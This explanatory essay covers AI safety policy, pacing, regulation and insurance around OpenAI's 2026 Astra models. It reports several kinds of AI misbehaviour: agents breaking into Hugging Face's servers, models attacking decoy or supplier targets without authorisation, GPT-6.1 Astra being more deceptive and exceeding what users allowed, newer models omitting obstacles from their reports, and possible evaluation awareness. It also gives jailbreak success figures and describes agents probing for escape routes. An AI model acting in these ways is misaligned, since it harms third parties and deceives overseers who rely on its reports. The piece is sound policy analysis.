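One is that criminals can't get much help from Astra. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would be weak protection. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds separate programs that look for abuse. If they caught 99% of the jailbreaks that got past the model, the chance over ten tries would fall below 1%. But a jailbreak that works on the model may also be more likely to get past these programs.

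The other claim is that Astra won't attack anyone on its own initiative. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach, and added decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a score of zero doesn't prove that the behaviour has gone. A model with a 3% chance of going after a decoy in each test would have about a 5% chance of doing so in none of 100 tests. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6 Astra as already "highly evaluation aware".

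An outside test was less reassuring. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran simulations in which a model could attack victims through their software suppliers without permission, and that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ, so both results may be right, and together they suggest that Astra's restraint depends on the situation.

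OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). A limited release lasting only days is unlikely to reveal rare faults. OpenAI was more careful with advanced cybersecurity work, which only a small group of testers could use Astra for at first. Other defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

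### What the delays cost

Astra came out 27 days after the August warning, so the warning can't have delayed it by more than that. The September pause was shorter, at 11 days. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model got onto the internet, and resumed on 1 October, as ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which OpenAI reported to its maintainers, so the pause may have made other users of that software safer.

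OpenAI took longer to make up for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

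Mint reports that the new model was less prone to what developers call laziness, the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. But OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and making sure that it didn't do unsafe or unauthorised things. Researchers with hard problems want a persistent assistant, but persistence also led OpenAI's agents to access Hugging Face's servers.

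Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out in October, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an upgrade. They then got a newer model that cost developers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Meanwhile they could keep using GPT-6 Astra or buy from a competitor, so they lost less than OpenAI did.

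These figures measure time, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of the products or discoveries that the delays prevented. Delays of a few weeks may also be too short to have a noticeable effect. Daybreak Blue could provide better evidence if OpenAI admits security teams gradually, because researchers could then compare how many flaws the admitted teams fix with how many similar teams fix while they wait.

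It is also unclear how much the wait for GPT-6.2 improved safety. OpenAI had criticised the way GPT-6.1 Astra told users about its work. Yet Infobae reports that both GPT-6.2 models fail to mention obstacles they met more often than GPT-6 Astra does. They also resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted when they refuse requests. They may still be more honest than the model OpenAI shelved, but a customer can't tell from these results how honest OpenAI requires a model to be.

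### The argument over pacing

OpenAI made these pauses voluntarily. Anthropic, its main rival, had gone further and pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument supports this change. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year and a careless rival has a 3% chance. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the combined risk falls from about 4% to 3%. But if its customers and engineers move to the rival, which then grows faster and has a 5% chance, the pause raises the combined risk to 5%. However, nobody can know beforehand how a rival will respond, and the company that judges whether its lead is significant also earns more if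 it doesn't pause.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Developers have to earn that back, which means staying ahead of one another.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever other companies did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the leading companies should pace themselves. Amodei wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. OpenAI's own rating gives his concern some support, since GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released at the High threshold for AI self-improvement. If AI shortens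 the time between generations of models, people have less time to correct the faults of each.

Coordination would solve the problem of pausing alone, but it would create others. A slower pace suits companies that are already ahead. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so they would probably need a government's permission. Mills also reports that some people distrust the independent evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, thinks pacing wouldn't be enough. He doubts that anyone can scale AI safely and thinks the top companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve their models.

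President Trump rejects a slowdown, writing in September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" According to Mills, he and others who expect AI to be safe point out that companies could face civil or criminal liability if their products are not. The argument about winning is strong against a long halt by one country, but weak against the pauses that have actually happened. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all its progress, which they didn't, a rival four months behind would have closed only about a fifth of the gap.

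The second part of Trump's case is a robustness-first argument. It depends on laws that hold companies responsible and on someone having the money to pay for the harm.

### Rules that act before harm and after it

The EU's AI Act mostly imposes duties before harm occurs. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring. Companies that sell AI for high-risk purposes must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Developers of the most powerful general models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents after they happen. Many ordinary uses of AI carry few duties or none.

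In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards firms need in order to comply were not ready. Waiting for them is sensible, because unclear rules can lead firms to withdraw lawful products, as one German app developer did under the data protection law. But the delay leaves job applicants without the protection for another 16 months.

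The AI Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a product goes on the market, which is the stage when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. For that stage, Europe relies more on rules that apply after harm. The rules on product liability change in December 2026, when a new directive starts to treat software as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the software was defective, but not that its maker was careless.

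American states have concentrated on making developers disclose what they do. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened. This deadline is generous because it runs from the determination rather than the incident. OpenAI would have met it after the Hugging Face breach, because the company announced its role as soon as it had established it, even though the agents had broken in more than a week earlier. Illinois relies on audits, which can find a neglected safeguard before anyone gets hurt but describe the company only as it was at the time of the audit.

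Trump's administration also backed measures to prevent harm, rather than leaving everything to the courts. On 29 September the president and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it has the same weakness as the pledge that Anthropic dropped.

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, the Federation of American Scientists' guide for policymakers, suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether that evidence will arrive before it is too late to act. This is a useful test of both camps. Evidence that a hiring tool is faulty will arrive while officials can still withdraw it, but evidence that an open-weight model helps people make biological weapons may come only after thousands of people have copied the model.

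### How insurers price unpredictability

Insurers that cover AI have to put a price on its risks. A premium covers the average loss, the insurer's expenses and the cost of keeping enough money in reserve for a bad year. Unpredictable AI mainly affects the last of these.

Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through a faulty AI agent. The average loss is $10,000 per business. If the faults are independent, about ten businesses will claim each year, and a reserve of $20 million will be enough in nearly every year. If investors want a 10% return for tying up that money, the reserve adds $2,000 per business, and the premium before expenses is $12,000. If the businesses instead all use the same model, and a single fault would hit them all at once, the average loss is the same but the insurer needs $1 billion in reserve. The premium then rises to $110,000,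 which hardly anyone would pay to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

Insurers can narrow what they cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for mistakes by chatbots. It could pay out if a chatbot did worse than expected, for example if its accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but the customer had to bear the losses from its normal rate of error. Other insurers try to avoid unexpected failures by restricting which systems they cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes some policies that cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read literally, the second condition would rule out every large language model, since Anthropic itself says developers can't fully control what a model does.

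Such terms discourage experimentation, because a firm that switches to a better model, or finds a new use for the old one, may lose its cover until the insurer agrees to the change. But the cover can also help a cautious customer to adopt AI in the first place. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, notes that insurers often simulate how a system behaves before they cover it, which amounts to an audit.

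Insurers also protect themselves by limiting how much they cover. Munich Re, for example, offers to cover errors by AI models for up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

The strictest option for insurers is to exclude AI from their policies. In late 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley proposed what it called an absolute exclusion for AI in some of its liability policies. In 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and it is considering more for agents. Insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, according to a count cited by Bloomberg Law, which says few insurers have put them into policies yet. The broker Aon says that more than 90% of the AI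 risks that insurance now covers are "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes them. Marsh, the largest broker, told insurers in October that excluding AI would be a step backwards and that it would advise clients to use other insurers. Marsh represents the buyers of insurance, so its objection is unsurprising, but it is right that pricing AI risks is better than leaving insurers and clients to dispute unclear policies.

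*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, concludes that if an AI agent attacks someone unprompted, the victim's ordinary cyber insurance may well pay. Such policies usually cover unauthorised access, whoever or whatever is behind it. The agent's operator is less likely to be covered. Its policy for professional mistakes generally applies only if someone alleges that the operator did something wrong, and its cyber policy may cover the attack only if it counts as a "system failure". So the harder the agent's behaviour was to foresee, the more likely the cost is to stay with the victim's insurer, and eventually with everyone who buys cyber insurance.

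Insurance might also give the White House accord some force. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the new White House task force on AI, suggested that if staff report a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer could sometimes use the report to refuse cover to the company's directors. Directors would then have a personal reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to prefer that nobody wrote it down.

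### Losses that nobody can pay

Liability makes companies careful only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The average damage to society is $500 million a year, so a safeguard that removed the danger would be worth up to that much. But the company can't lose more than it owns, however large the disaster, so its own average loss is $50 million a year. On financial grounds alone, it would reject a safeguard that cost $100 million a year.

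If W is the company's wealth, L the damage and p its probability, the company's expected payment is

p × min(L, W),

where min means the smaller of the two. Insurance would help if a policy could cover the difference, because the insurer would then charge for the full danger and insist on precautions. It can't help when the loss is also larger than the insurer's reserves. The Wall Street Journal report says a major incident could swamp even the largest developers' finances, and Bloomberg Law says that harm "on a civilizational scale" would make insurance largely irrelevant. Criminal penalties could still frighten executives whose company had nothing left, though prosecutors would have to prove a crime, and some disasters would leave no court to hear the case.

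Some people in the industry want the American government to pay for losses above a certain size. Nuclear power has had a similar arrangement since 1957. Reactor operators buy private insurance and agree to share the cost of larger accidents, and federal law limits their total liability, now to about $16 billion. This helped create an industry that private insurers would not have covered alone, but it leaves the public with the worst losses. The government accepted that risk while requiring every reactor to have a licence before it could operate. An AI company that asked for the same guarantee without licensing would be asking for a much better deal than the nuclear industry got.

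### Narrow limits and wide freedom

No payment can make up for the largest losses, so somebody has to prevent them, and the least burdensome way is to restrict only the uses that could cause them. Wray (2026), who advises companies on AI governance, argues in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* for limiting what AI systems may do, where they may operate and how much they may do without supervision, rather than restricting their intelligence. The FAS guide similarly would reserve the closest oversight for systems that could do outsized harm, while speeding up defensive uses.

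In a test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 release with recent flaws in Chrome and V8, the new Astra ran its own instructions on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reports. OpenAI tightened its default limits on cybersecurity requests, but in the same release it cut the price and gave ordinary subscribers access to a model for building spreadsheets and helping with scientific work.

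The GPT-6.2 models are better than GPT-6 Astra at finding and exploiting flaws, but OpenAI admits that the limits make them less useful for cybersecurity tasks that the rules allow. This affects people who look for flaws in order to fix them, because their work is almost identical to an attacker's until the last step. OpenAI also warned at Astra's launch that its monitoring might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially when an agent had been running for a long time. Giving verified defenders wider access reduces the problem, but a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may find it hard to qualify.

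Narrow limits also need someone to enforce them. OpenAI can refuse a request because it runs the model on computers it controls, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Limits on what customers may ask for also don't stop an agent from straying from a harmless task on its own. GPT-6.1 Astra had this fault, and OpenAI held back the whole model.
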